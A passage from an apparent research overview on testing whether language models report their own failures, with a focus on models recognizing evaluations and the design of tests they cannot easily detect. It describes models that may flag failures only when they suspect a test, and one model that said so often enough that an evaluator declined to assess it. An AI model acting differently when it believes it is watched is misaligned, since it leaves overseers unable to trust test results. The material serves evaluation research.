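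Most awkwardly, a model might flag its failures only when it suspects a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Each model answered up to five yes-or-no questions about each transcript, chosen because they worked well for that model. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and each company's newest closed model scored higher than its older ones.

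This measures whether models can recognize a test when asked, but not whether recognizing it changes their behavior, on which the evidence is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work in which changing a model's internal representation of being tested shifted behavior in different directions for different models, and a study in which adding or removing written remarks about a test had little effect on the answers. A model may therefore respond to a test without mentioning it.

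*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model so often said it was being tested.

Developers can first measure how recognizable their own test is by mixing its inputs with logged real ones and asking the model which are which. The goal is an AUROC near 0.5, which is chance. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues found that every model in one experiment judged transcripts written by a particular Claude model to be the most like real use, so both sets should come from the same model. Their formats should match as well, because *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that how well models spot tests varies largely with the benchmark's format.

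The next check is to change only the cues that suggest a test and compare how often the model flags its failures, much as Anthropic edited the evidence in its reruns. Suppose the model flags 90% of its failures when the prompt looks like an exam, but 60% when the same questions look like ordinary work. The developers should plan for 60%. If they have access to the activations, they can also try to suppress the model's internal representation of being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which this made a model behave during a test as it did with real users, although the researchers had deliberately trained that model to behave differently in the two settings.

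Canaries, or planted test tasks, are hardest for a model to recognize as tests when they are mixed into real work. Mitchell and colleagues suggest giving an agent an impossible task, such as summarizing a deleted file, to see whether it reports the problem or invents a summary. A company can include a few of these tasks in each week's ordinary work, provided that a false answer can't reach a customer.

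### What existing tests cover

Existing studies cover most of the steps separately.

| Part of the protocol | Closest existing work | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Regimes that outsiders can label | AbstentionBench, with several named kinds of unanswerable question | Regimes from a developer's own record of failures |
| Fresh failure rates | Yang and colleagues | Tasks that a program can't grade |
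| Matched inputs | *Load-Bearing Context* | Regimes other than a missing example |
| Held-out regimes | De Negri and colleagues, with held-out prompt sources | Held-out kinds of failure |
| False-alarm budget and lead time | De Negri and colleagues | A receiver who needs time to respond |
| Outcome with the receiver | Madras and colleagues, with a simulated receiver | People, over months |
| Recognizable tests | Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues | The effect on flagging |

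Combining the steps is difficult partly because they need different mixtures of inputs. Matched pairs work best when about half the inputs are in the regime. A receiver who saw that mixture would learn to trust the flags, since about 95% of them would be right, but the share of correct flags would be very different at work.

A realistic mixture takes far more of the receiver's time. To observe 1,000 failures at a rate of 1%, the contract model would have to answer 100,000 questions and would raise 5,850 flags. At five minutes each, a lawyer would need almost 490 hours to check them. The developers could instead run the matched pairs without a receiver, which requires only computing time, and test the lawyer on a smaller realistic sample. With 100 failures, she would check 585 flags in about 49 hours. That sample is large enough to show whether she ignores most flags, but too small to measure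 her performance on each regime separately.
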